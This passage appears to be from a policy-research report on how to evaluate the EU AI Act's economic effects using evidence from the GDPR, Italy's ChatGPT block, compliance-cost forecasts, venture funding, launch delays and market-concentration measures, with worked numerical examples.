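The share of job adverts asking for cybersecurity skills in highly exposed industries, relative to less exposed ones, rose by 26 per cent after the first reform and by 52 per cent after the second. The reforms also seem to have lowered the rate at which new firms entered these industries by up to 12 per cent and raised the rate at which firms closed by up to 13 per cent.

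The 12 per cent fall in the entry rate and the 13 per cent rise in the exit rate followed different reforms, so it would be wrong to quote them together as the effect of the GDPR. The entry rate, which averaged 12 per cent, fell by 1.4 percentage points after the 2018 act. Its fall after the 2015 reform was smaller and not statistically significant. The exit rate, which averaged 7 per cent, rose by 0.9 points after the 2015 reform, and after 2018 it was 0.7 points above its original level.

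The measure of exposure has weaknesses too. It uses the number of firms rather than the share of firms, so a large industry can look heavily policed because it is large. It also includes cases from after the 2015 reform. If the regulator turned to an industry only in 2016, the study treats that industry as exposed from the start. The study period also includes the Brexit referendum and the first year of the pandemic, which hit some industries much harder than others. The study controls for shocks to each local area, but this does not remove a nationwide shock to retail or finance.

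The hiring result is more convincing than the results on entry and exit. Demand for cybersecurity skills moved in parallel in the two groups before 2015, and the later increase came from data-intensive firms, as one would expect. Pub closures in 2020 could have distorted the exit rate, but they would not explain increased demand for security specialists at data-intensive firms.

Enforcement also differs between countries, but fines are a poor measure of strictness. Johnson reports that by September 2022 Spain had issued the most GDPR fines (496), while Luxembourg had imposed the largest total (€746 million). Fines depend partly on how many firms break the law and where the largest firms have their headquarters. Multinationals can choose their main regulator by choosing where in the EU to put their headquarters, so those that most want leniency may pick a country with a lenient regulator.

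Researchers therefore prefer a measure of strictness from before the law. Some GDPR research uses a 2008 survey of businesses' views on data protection in their country. The GDPR cannot have influenced the answers, because the EU adopted it eight years later. If the law's effects come through enforcement, they should be larger in countries whose regulators already had a reputation for strictness. According to Johnson's review, several researchers found such differences.

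The method assumes that a regulator's reputation in 2008 still predicts its behaviour after 2018. An evaluator can test this by checking whether the survey predicts later inspections or warnings. The method also assumes that countries with strict regulators don't differ from other countries in other ways that affect the outcome. Richer consumers or larger technology sectors in those countries could produce the same pattern.

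For the AI Act, researchers could survey firms about their national authorities now, before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Such a survey would not help with general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises all their providers, so supervision does not vary between countries.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

National regulators sometimes act so abruptly that nobody has time to prepare. In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours with little concern that people had changed their behaviour in anticipation of the block.

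Three papers use public activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, to measure the block's effect on software developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in place, and later replaced it with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, covers a longer period.

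| Paper | Developers | Comparison countries | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two workdays before and after, for the main result | Software releases fell by about 50 per cent, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four workdays before and after | No significant change in overall output |
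| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent |

The estimated 50 per cent fall is small in absolute terms, at 1.2 percentage points, because only 2.4 per cent of developers with an organisational affiliation published a release on a given day. Three broader measures of these developers' activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers without an affiliation.

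The two later papers contradict each other about beginners. In the 2024 analysis, less experienced developers became more productive without ChatGPT. The share who produced anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent, although the rise was only weakly statistically significant. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these developers' proposed code changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been costing beginners time. Bonabi and colleagues find that beginners lost the most productivity, and argue that a few days is too short a period for judging software development.

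A longer period captures slower effects, but it also gives unrelated events in Italy more time to affect the result. An average fall of 6.4 per cent in output is also large for a tool that only some developers used. If a quarter of them relied on ChatGPT and the others were unaffected, output among its users must have fallen by about 26 per cent. That seems a lot when users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, or switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy after the block.

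*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a tighter comparison, between analysts based in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same firm. News about the firm should have affected both groups. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block and appeared to use less AI, according to software that detects AI-written text. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found wider gaps between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares, a sign that trading had become more difficult. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI also underperformed by about 8.7 per cent. A month without one chatbot cannot explain so large an effect, so investors may have feared further restrictions.

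Even if all these estimates were right, we could learn little from them about the AI Act. The block removed a product overnight, whereas most of the Act leaves products on sale and requires their makers to test, document or label them. Firms also have years to prepare for the Act, and its costs fall first on providers rather than users. The Italian studies are most relevant when a company withholds a product from Europe because of the law, and even then only for the first few weeks, before users find a substitute. What OpenAI did to get the block lifted is the part of the episode most like ordinary regulation, but the studies do not measure what it cost the company or whether it improved anyone's privacy.

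## Measuring costs, investment and innovation

Evaluators of the AI Act can start with compliance costs, because they can compare what firms actually spend with the forecast the European Commission published in 2021.

### The forecasts from 2021

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made an early estimate of the cost of complying with five planned requirements. They listed the tasks the requirements would create, estimated the time for each task from the German government's standard tables, and added the price of outside data, services and extra staff. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the total was €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

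The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) started from the same numbers and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000:

| Step in the calculation | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| All five requirements, for a provider that meets none of them yet | €29,277 |
| Without accuracy and robustness work, which the Commission assumed well-run firms do anyway | €18,544 |
| Without human oversight, which the user pays for | €10,780 |
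| Without roughly another third, for other work that firms would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 |

Both figures could be right, for different firms. They differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what a provider would do without the law. Renda and colleagues also describe the labour part of their figure as an annual cost, while the Commission treats its figure as a fixed cost of each new system. That could make a large difference for a system that stays on sale for five years.

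The Commission estimated the total cost for the EU by assuming that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. This gave €100 million to €500 million for 2025, plus about €100 million for outside assessments. The total leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a firm controls its own work. Renda and colleagues estimated that cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. The Commission presumed that companies needing an outside assessment already had such a system. That is plausible for a maker of surgical robots, but a start-up that sells hiring software may well not have one, and it needs one even though it can assess its product itself.

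Mueller, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, published a much larger and better-known estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also wrote that a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment. But the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10 per cent of the total. Correcting that alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, and some of that would pay for work that firms would do anyway.

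The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. It is probably the highest cost of setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, so it is a worst case for a firm without one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff call it misleading to include this cost, because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. A survey of high-risk providers could settle whether most of them do, if researchers conduct it before the rules apply in December 2027.

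Newer figures are also hard to compare. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats Mueller's total in its headline and gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm with 50 workers. *Making digital regulation work*, on the OECD's AI policy site, projects costs starting at about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized firms. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates the cost to companies at €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues gave the same figure as their upper estimate for 2025, but for the global AI industry.

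### Testing a cost forecast

The cost of a law is the extra spending it causes. Suppose a vendor spends €40,000 on testing a new hiring tool and would have spent €25,000 anyway because its customers insist on tests. The law has cost it €15,000, but the vendor may well report €40,000 in a survey on "compliance spending". Researchers can reduce this error by asking which tasks the firm did for earlier products and checking the answers against old invoices and time sheets. They should also separate one-off costs from yearly ones, and costs per firm from costs per product, since one quality management system can serve ten products.

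Surveys of GDPR compliance costs can give very different results. Renda and colleagues cite one in which nine out of ten small and medium-sized firms in Dublin spent €5,000 to prepare, and another in which 74 per cent of such firms spent more than $100,000. The second comes from DataGrail, which sells privacy software.

Renda and colleagues left out the cost of external lawyers and consultants because it varies so much between firms. That omission may be large. Industry experts interviewed for *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) said that the largest and most lasting cost of the GDPR was working out what the law required, rather than the technology. Amazon funded that research, and interviews can't show how large the cost was. Still, lawyers' bills are easy to add to a cost survey.

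The 2021 forecast covered the cost of five requirements from a discussion paper, not the final text, so a comparison with it also has to allow for changes in the law. If high-risk providers spend twice as much as the Commission expected, the forecast may have been too low, or the final law may require more.

### Inferring costs from behaviour

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a global cloud-computing provider rather than asking firms for information. The records show how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they used each month from 2015 to 2021. The study compares EU firms with similar US firms in the same industry. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing, relative to the US firms.

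To turn this into a cost, the researchers estimated how firms combine data and computing. They found that the two are strong complements, so a firm with less data cannot easily make up for it with more computing. They then calculated that data must have become 22 per cent more expensive to explain the change in behaviour, beyond any change in cloud prices. The estimate was 20 per cent in a draft from December 2024.

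Yet total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The December draft, which gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, explains why. Data makes up 19 per cent of the cost of producing information, and computing makes up the rest. A 20 per cent rise in the cost of data therefore raises the cost of information by about 0.20 × 0.19, or 3.8 per cent (Demirer and colleagues get 3.7). Information is a small part of what most firms spend, so total variable costs rose by 0.47 per cent for software firms and by less in other industries. Across all EU firms in the industries studied, this adds up to about €16 billion a year. A lobbyist could quote the 26 per cent or the €16 billion from the same study in which a defender of the law could find the 0.1 per cent.

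The 26 per cent fall in storage is also only partly a cost. The GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, so some of the fall is an intended effect of the law.

The results were similar for start-ups, which tend to do all their computing in the cloud, and for firms that used only one cloud provider. That makes it less likely that firms had just moved their data elsewhere. But the estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, so it leaves out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, which burden small firms most. The last step, from the cost of information to total costs, is a rough calculation that relies partly on other researchers' estimates.

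### Venture capital

In a study summarised by NBER, Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman examined 97,717 investment deals made from 2014 to 2019 in the United States and 24 EU countries. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21 per cent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent. The researchers estimated the lost US investment at about $1.6 billion a year. They found no significant fall in EU deals by EU investors, and the decline in US investment eased over time. Two of the four researchers had support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

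European start-ups seem to have become harder to judge from a distance after the GDPR. New ventures that had never raised money lost more investment than those with a track record, and the average distance between lead investors and EU start-ups shrank by 14 per cent. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, and the share of EU deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points. If the GDPR had only made start-ups less profitable, one would expect European investors to pull back too, although they may have stayed because they had fewer alternatives.

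Some of the 21 per cent may therefore reflect American funds changing roles. When a fund that would have led a deal joins as a junior partner instead, the number of US-led deals falls by one, but the start-up still gets its money. Founders care about total funding from all investors, so that should be the main outcome in a study of the AI Act.

Total AI funding can mislead evaluators because a few deals dominate it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* reports that mega-deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. Suppose that in one year 99 start-ups raise €5 million each and one raises €1.5 billion. If a law halved the funding of the 99, the total would fall by only 12 per cent, but if the large deal were delayed until the following year, it would fall by 75 per cent. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of deals and the median amount.

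### Patents, profits and apps

We can't infer from investment in a start-up whether it will invent anything. Johnson calls the evidence on innovation after the GDPR mixed, though several studies suggest that the law constrained innovation that relies on data.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation because many software products have none and many patents never lead to a product. A law can also increase patenting by creating a problem for firms to solve. For example, Frey and Presidente found more privacy-related patents among firms exposed to the GDPR. Evaluators should therefore count inventions that help firms comply separately from the rest. A count of new products is closer to what consumers get, but it can hide a shift from new ideas to minor updates. Evaluators can also survey firms about how much of their revenue comes from products that are new to the market and how much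 from improved versions of old ones.

Koski and Valmari (2020), like Frey and Presidente, studied accounting measures of firms' performance. These measures can show a fall in profits, but they can't show whether the law wastes money or has stopped a firm from earning it in a way the law was meant to end, such as selling data without a valid legal basis.

Demirer and colleagues cite research, including work by Janßen and colleagues, which found that the GDPR drove apps from the market and discouraged new ones. A count of exits gives a torch app that sold its users' locations the same weight as a useful diary for people with diabetes. Researchers can make the count more informative by recording how many people used each app and what data it collected before it disappeared.

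The value of apps that were never built is harder to measure because they leave no record. Suppose developers used to release 1,000 apps a quarter, of which 50 reached 100,000 users, and after a law takes effect they release 600. If 50 apps still reach that many users, the law probably deterred mainly apps that few people would have used. If only 30 do, the success rate is still 5%, so the missing apps were probably about as good as the others. The test is imperfect because having fewer competitors may make it easier for the remaining apps to become popular.

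### Evidence that rules can attract money

Regulation can also help an industry by increasing customers' trust or letting investors know what the rules will be. The Commission forecast that small AI firms would benefit most from greater trust, because customers don't know their names. Evaluators can test this by checking whether small vendors of high-risk systems gain customers relative to well-known ones once the rules apply.

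The most direct evidence comes from cryptocurrency. In her master's thesis, *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, Raquel Soares (2026) compared European start-ups covered by the EU's crypto law with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. She found that the law raised quarterly funding by 7 to 9 per cent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 per cent, while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

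Investors may plausibly value a licence in an industry known for fraud, but that does not carry over easily to AI, which attracts enormous investment without one. The comparison is also fragile because crypto markets crashed in 2022, and Hong Kong introduced its own licensing rules in 2023, so part of the comparison group became regulated too.

Johnson's review mentions another result in favour of legal certainty. When the EU recognises a country's data protection as adequate, so that firms can send personal data there freely, digital trade rises by 6 to 14 per cent. But this recognition removes a barrier that EU law created, so the result shows the value of an exemption more than the value of the law. It also depends on decisions about one country, the United States.

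Regulation can lead companies to fund safety work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that responsible AI staff often cite regulation, including laws that don't apply yet, to persuade their employers to fund their work. An evaluator would find this spending among the compliance costs, although it may also improve products.

### Experiments on managers

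Researchers have run an experiment on AI rules instead of waiting for a law. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly chose which managers would read about regulation before answering questions about their plans. One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI. Others read about regulation by their industry's agency, existing laws that already apply to AI, or California's privacy law, and a control group read about none of these.

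Managers were randomly assigned what to read, so the groups should have been alike in everything else. Those who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16 per cent fewer business processes. The average manager planned to use it in about 3.4, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, so the fall is roughly half a process. Managers who read about the general law also moved 3 percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, mainly from staff training and buying AI packages. The fall in planned adoption was larger in firms with revenue below $10 million. Plans to file patents rose in healthcare and fell in retail.

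The 16 per cent figure probably overstates the proposed law's effect. According to Brookings, all four texts made managers less willing to adopt AI, including the one about laws already in force. Since that text described no new duty, it could only have reminded managers of legal risks or told them about laws they hadn't known of. Managers probably reacted to the general-law text partly for the same reasons. Subtracting the effect of the existing-law text from that of the general-law text would give a better estimate of what the new law adds.

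The experiment also measured managers' intentions right after they had read about regulation. They might have forgotten what they read a week later, or adopted AI anyway once their competitors did. The survey dates from 2019, when far fewer firms had tried AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) published a later version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, but it still measures intentions rather than behaviour.

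Researchers can fix this by going back to the same firms. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's productivity gains and how many firms in their industry used it, then tracked them. A year later, AI adoption was more likely in informed firms where the survey respondent had a lot of say in decisions. Researchers could similarly give randomly chosen European firms accurate information about their duties under the AI Act. Most would learn that they have almost none. If the informed firms then adopted more AI than uninformed firms, fear of the law would have been holding them back more than its actual requirements.

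### Surveys of developers

In a survey by the App Association, a trade group, 58 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays because of regulation, as did 44 per cent of developers in the United States, which has no general AI law. That leaves at most a 14-point difference to explain, and the European figure combines the EU with the UK, where the AI Act does not apply. Jones (2025) reported in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that more than a third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while about 60 per cent said they had not.

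The survey's best-known result is that delays cost the average small European tech firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. No firm reported that loss. The association calculated it, and most of it consists of savings that firms supposedly missed because AI models reached them late:

missed savings = operating costs × share of the year lost × 0.1785

The last number combines the share of firms that save money with AI (85 per cent), the share that face delays (60 per cent), and two assumptions about how much the delays matter. But the formula leaves out how much money AI saves. With operating costs of $1.75 million and a one-year delay, it gives about $313,000, as if AI would otherwise have cut every affected firm's costs to zero. The median saving in the association's own survey was 8.9 per cent. Including it reduces the $313,000 to about $28,000, and the total loss to between $38,000 and $90,000.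 The rest of that total also rests on an assumption, that firms which lost clients lost 5 to 10 per cent of their revenue.

A better survey would ask companies about one product at a time, including which feature they removed, when they removed it, which legal provision was the reason, and whether they still offer it elsewhere. Researchers could then check the answers by trying the product in two countries.

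### Measuring late and withheld launches

Large AI companies' launch dates are public, so researchers can measure delays without a survey. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 per cent were released late or not at all in the EU, and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26 per cent.

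The researchers tentatively named regulation, mostly data protection law, as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for these models. They found no late or missing public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026. US export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and restricted access to Mythos, may now be the greater obstacle.

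This makes early 2026 a useful baseline. If late launches return to the EU after August 2026 but not to the UK, the AI Act becomes a plausible cause, because the two have similar data protection laws. To find out, researchers can list every product and model that the chosen companies announce in the United States. A list of models alone could miss some delays. Google's AI Overviews, for instance, reached Europe nine months after the United States, and then only eight EU countries, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

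For each release, researchers record the first day on which an ordinary customer could use it, separately for each country and each form of access. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but developers could build on the model from the first day. A single date would leave out one of these facts. Researchers should also record releases to selected organisations separately and note any features missing from the European version.

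The average launch delay is misleading when some products never arrive. Suppose a company launches ten models in the United States. Six reach the EU the same day, two arrive after 60 days, and two are still unavailable after 200 days. The average delay of the eight that arrived is 15 days. If the company had withheld the two slow ones as well, the average would drop to zero, although Europeans would be worse off. A better measure is the share available after a fixed time, which here is 60 per cent after 30 days and 80 per cent after 90.

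The cause of a delayed launch is harder to establish than its date. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for delaying its Apple Intelligence features, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link unclear and said Apple's reasons might have been strategic. Researchers should allow "unknown" as a cause and give more weight to a regulator's letter or an internal document than to a press statement.

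Comparisons between countries can rule out some explanations for a late launch. If a product is available in the UK but not in Ireland, missing language support is not the reason, because people in both countries speak English. If it is late in both, the AI Act is a less likely cause, because it does not apply in the UK, though a company may treat Europe as one market. Researchers should also compare the version released in Europe with the American one. If the company added an option for users to keep their data out of training, Europeans benefited from the delay. If nothing changed, the delay may have brought no benefit, unless the company used the time for checks that found no problem.

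## Measuring market concentration

A law can shift business from small firms to large ones even if it costs the industry little in total. Total costs and investment won't show that shift, so evaluators need to study market shares separately.

### Why a rule can favour large firms

Large firms can spread a fixed compliance cost over more sales. If a quality management system costs €300,000 to set up, that is 15 per cent of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million, but 0.3 per cent for a company that earns €100 million.

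Business customers may also drop their smaller suppliers. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues point out in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) that under the GDPR a website can share liability for what its technology suppliers do with visitors' data. A website that can't check every supplier has a reason to keep only the biggest, which can afford more lawyers. Sharing data within one company is also less risky than sharing it between companies, which favours suppliers that offer many services.

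Finally, if a law requires users' consent, people may give it more readily to a company they have heard of.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are measured in per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. When the GDPR took effect, US regulators considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500.

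Suppose a new law makes customers more cautious about using outside suppliers. The largest supplier loses 10 per cent of its customers and the other two lose 40 per cent:

| Supplier | Customers before | Share before | Customers after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | 45 | 60% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 18 | 24% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 12 | 16% |
| Total | 100 | | 75 | |

The index rises from 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800 to 60² + 24² + 16² = 4,432, even though every supplier lost customers and the market shrank by a quarter. If all three had lost a quarter of their customers, the index would have stayed at 3,800. A rise in the index therefore doesn't mean the largest firm gained customers, and evaluators should publish customer numbers alongside it.

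### Website technology after the GDPR

Websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers' servers directly, so researchers can see which suppliers a site uses without asking anyone. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, and Peukert and colleagues used this to study the GDPR.

| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
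|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27,303 | 110,706 |
| Period | May to December 2018 | May 2017 to November 2018 |
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | California |
| Immediate fall | 15% fewer suppliers per site | 7.6% fewer outside domains per site, for EU sites with EU audiences |
| Immediate change in the index | From 146 to 171 (+17%) | Up 16 points from 951 (+1.7%) |

Neither team had a comparison group unaffected by the law. Johnson and colleagues compared a scan from the two days before the deadline with one from a week after it. The average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and three quarters of that fall came within days of the deadline. Little else could have changed so many websites so suddenly. Peukert and colleagues had a year of earlier data, so they could measure how far the numbers departed from their previous trend.

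Both teams found that Google was behind the rise in concentration. Johnson and colleagues found that among sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9 per cent kept Google. When they left out Google and Facebook, the index fell from 46 to 43. Google and Facebook also lost customers. The share of sites that used Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent, but Facebook's share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent.

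The increase was also larger where the GDPR applied more directly. The index rose by 19 per cent among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by 6 per cent among the rest. Users' trust in well-known suppliers does not seem to have been the reason. The index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that did not, and hardly any site showed its visitors a list of suppliers.

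The two studies' estimates of the increase differ. Peukert and colleagues treated all of Google as one firm, while Johnson and colleagues counted its services separately. This explains why Peukert and colleagues' index starts so much higher, but not why the increases differ. If we combine Google's services in Johnson and colleagues' data, the index still rises by about 22 per cent, from roughly 860 to 1,050. A likelier reason is that 62 per cent of the sites in the larger sample were outside the EU and had no EU audience. The GDPR does not apply to those sites, and they cut their outside domains by only 2.2 per cent. The estimate of 16 points is also imprecise. It is based on 37 points in time, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29.

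Measured concentration depends on the choice of market as well as the choice of firm. The index of 146 treats all website technology as one market, even though a site can't use a video player to measure its visitors. In audience measurement alone, the index was already 4,116 before the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues found that Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players, so the same law can raise concentration in one market and lower it in another.

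### What the rebound means

By the end of 2018, the average site had about as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and the overall concentration index had returned to its earlier level. The 17 per cent increase measured one week after the deadline was therefore not a lasting effect of the law. But in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, sites still had 6 per cent fewer suppliers at the end of the year, and the index for that category was still 6 per cent higher.

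The rebound does not show that the law had no lasting effect. The number of suppliers per site had grown by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 suppliers by December 2018, slightly more than it did. Johnson and colleagues calculate that this growth would account for about a fifth of the rebound. Websites restored only a third of the links they had cut, and most of their new links were to existing suppliers they had not used before.

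Weak enforcement may explain much of the rest. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have cut suppliers out of fear and added new ones when nothing happened. This explanation fits what happened after the advertising industry introduced stricter consent rules in autumn 2020 and after the French regulator set websites a deadline in spring 2021. Both times, sites again used fewer suppliers and the market became more concentrated.

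The evidence suggests that when websites are under pressure to cut suppliers, they cut the small ones first. Researchers can't use it to determine how concentrated the market would have become if the pressure had lasted, because they would need to know how the market would have developed without the law.

### Traffic to small and large websites

The GDPR may also have affected competition among the websites themselves. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) used synthetic control to study visits to 6,286 popular sites. After 18 months, visits were down by 21.5 per cent for the smallest tenth of sites and by 9.0 per cent for the largest tenth. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the GDPR increased concentration.

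They infer that from the losses and do not calculate an index. Most of the gap comes from the smallest tenth of sites, since those in the next four tenths lost only 10 to 12 per cent. If the smallest tenth together received 1 per cent of all visits, their losses would be about 0.2 per cent of the market. That could put many of them out of business and barely change a concentration index. An evaluator who cares about the variety of websites should therefore count how many survive.

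The comparison sites came from the same industry but did not have to be the same size. If small sites were losing visitors to large ones everywhere, the estimated effect of the law could include part of that shift.

The data, which are estimates from the company SimilarWeb, may also omit visits that small sites actually received. According to Johnson's review, it is unclear how SimilarWeb accounts for people who refuse tracking, and indirect evidence suggests that small sites get consent less often. Miller and colleagues checked their results against a source that counts visits without needing consent and found no significant difference in the estimated effect. This supports their estimate of the average effect, but the claim about concentration requires the data to be equally accurate for small and large sites.

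### Choosing the market and the shares for AI

For the AI Act, an evaluator should measure at least four markets separately, because the Act affects them in different ways:

- **Models:** the Act regulates their providers directly, but there are few of them.
- **Hosting:** most effects would be indirect, for example if customers choose a large cloud company because it offers help with compliance.
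- **Applications:** the high-risk rules apply here, and there are many small vendors.
- **Auditors and compliance software:** the Act itself creates much of the demand.

Evidence from the GDPR suggests how AI regulation may affect concentration among compliance suppliers. By the end of 2018, websites' use of privacy-compliance suppliers had more than doubled from a very low level, and the concentration index for that market had risen by 57 per cent.

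Measuring concentration in only one market can miss concentration among its suppliers. Suppose 50 vendors of hiring tools each have 2 per cent of sales. The index is 50 × 2² = 200, which looks like healthy competition. But if half of these tools run on one company's model and half on another's, the index for the underlying models is 5,000. A law that pushed all 50 vendors to the same model would double the model index to 10,000 and leave the index for hiring tools unchanged.

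The next choice is how to measure market shares. Revenue gives no weight to models that people can download and run for free. Downloads include these models, but one download may serve a million users and another none, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly. Usage, such as the amount of text a model processes, is closer to what customers choose, but companies rarely publish it and a few heavy users can dominate it.

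Suppose company A processes 40 units of text at €10 each and company B processes 60 units at €1 each. A has 87 per cent of the revenue but 40 per cent of the usage, so which company leads the market depends on the measure. The index is about 7,700 by revenue and 5,200 by usage. If a law moves customers from B to A, the index by revenue rises while the index by usage at first falls. Evaluators should choose a main measure before they see the results and publish the others as checks. Johnson and colleagues did something similar when they also weighted each site by its traffic, and their main conclusion did not change.

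### Separating the law from the cost of computing

The AI market would probably become concentrated even without regulation, because few companies can afford the computing power needed to train a leading model. A rise in a concentration index after the AI Act is therefore not evidence against the Act. So few firms develop frontier models that one new model can change market shares more than the law does.

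Comparing applications gives a better test. Expensive computing should affect both credit scoring, which the law treats as high-risk, and fraud detection, which it does not. If the concentration index rises by 500 points in credit scoring and 300 in fraud detection, the estimated effect of the law is 200 points.

That estimate is fragile because it compares only two markets, however many firms they contain. A merger between two firms, each with 10 per cent of the market, would also raise the index by 200 points, since 20² − 10² − 10² = 200. The firms might have merged to share the costs of complying with the law, or for unrelated reasons.

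Data on individual firms allow more detailed comparisons. Suppose that small vendors of credit-scoring software lose 15 per cent of their customers and large ones lose 5 per cent, a gap of 10 percentage points. In fraud detection, the comparison market, small vendors lose 8 per cent and large ones 4 per cent, a gap of 4 points. The law then seems to have widened the gap by 6 points. Evaluators should include vendors that closed and count new firms separately, since a law can also raise concentration by keeping new firms out.

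Looking for a sudden change within days of a deadline worked well for website technology, but it will probably fail for high-risk AI because the exemption for existing systems gives customers little reason to switch vendors that week. Researchers should instead look at new contracts, especially at whether buyers who used to consider small vendors still do.

A rise in concentration is not necessarily harmful, even when it is measured well. Customers may choose large suppliers because their products are better or comply more fully with the law. The two website studies had no data on prices, so they can't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more. A study of AI vendors should record prices and quality along with market shares.

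### Can reliefs and standards offset the burden?

Defenders of regulation can reply that lawmakers know about these problems and can correct them. For example, the AI Act lets small firms submit simplified technical documentation. Shared standards could also help small firms by saving them legal fees.

Simplified documentation for small vendors answers the argument about fixed costs well, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about cautious customers. A bank that fears liability may still prefer a large vendor even if the small one has cheaper paperwork, and simplified documentation could even make the bank more nervous. The GDPR provides some evidence of this preference for large vendors. The advertising industry created a shared standard for passing on users' consent choices, and Google and Facebook did not join it in 2018. Websites had to do extra work to keep using them, and most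 did. However, the standard came out just before the GDPR deadline, so it had little time to help smaller suppliers.

Researchers can test a relief measure for small firms by comparing the compliance costs and sales of firms just above and just below its size limit. If the measure lowers costs but small vendors still lose customers, compliance costs were not the main problem. The result may not hold for firms far below the limit, such as a start-up with five employees.

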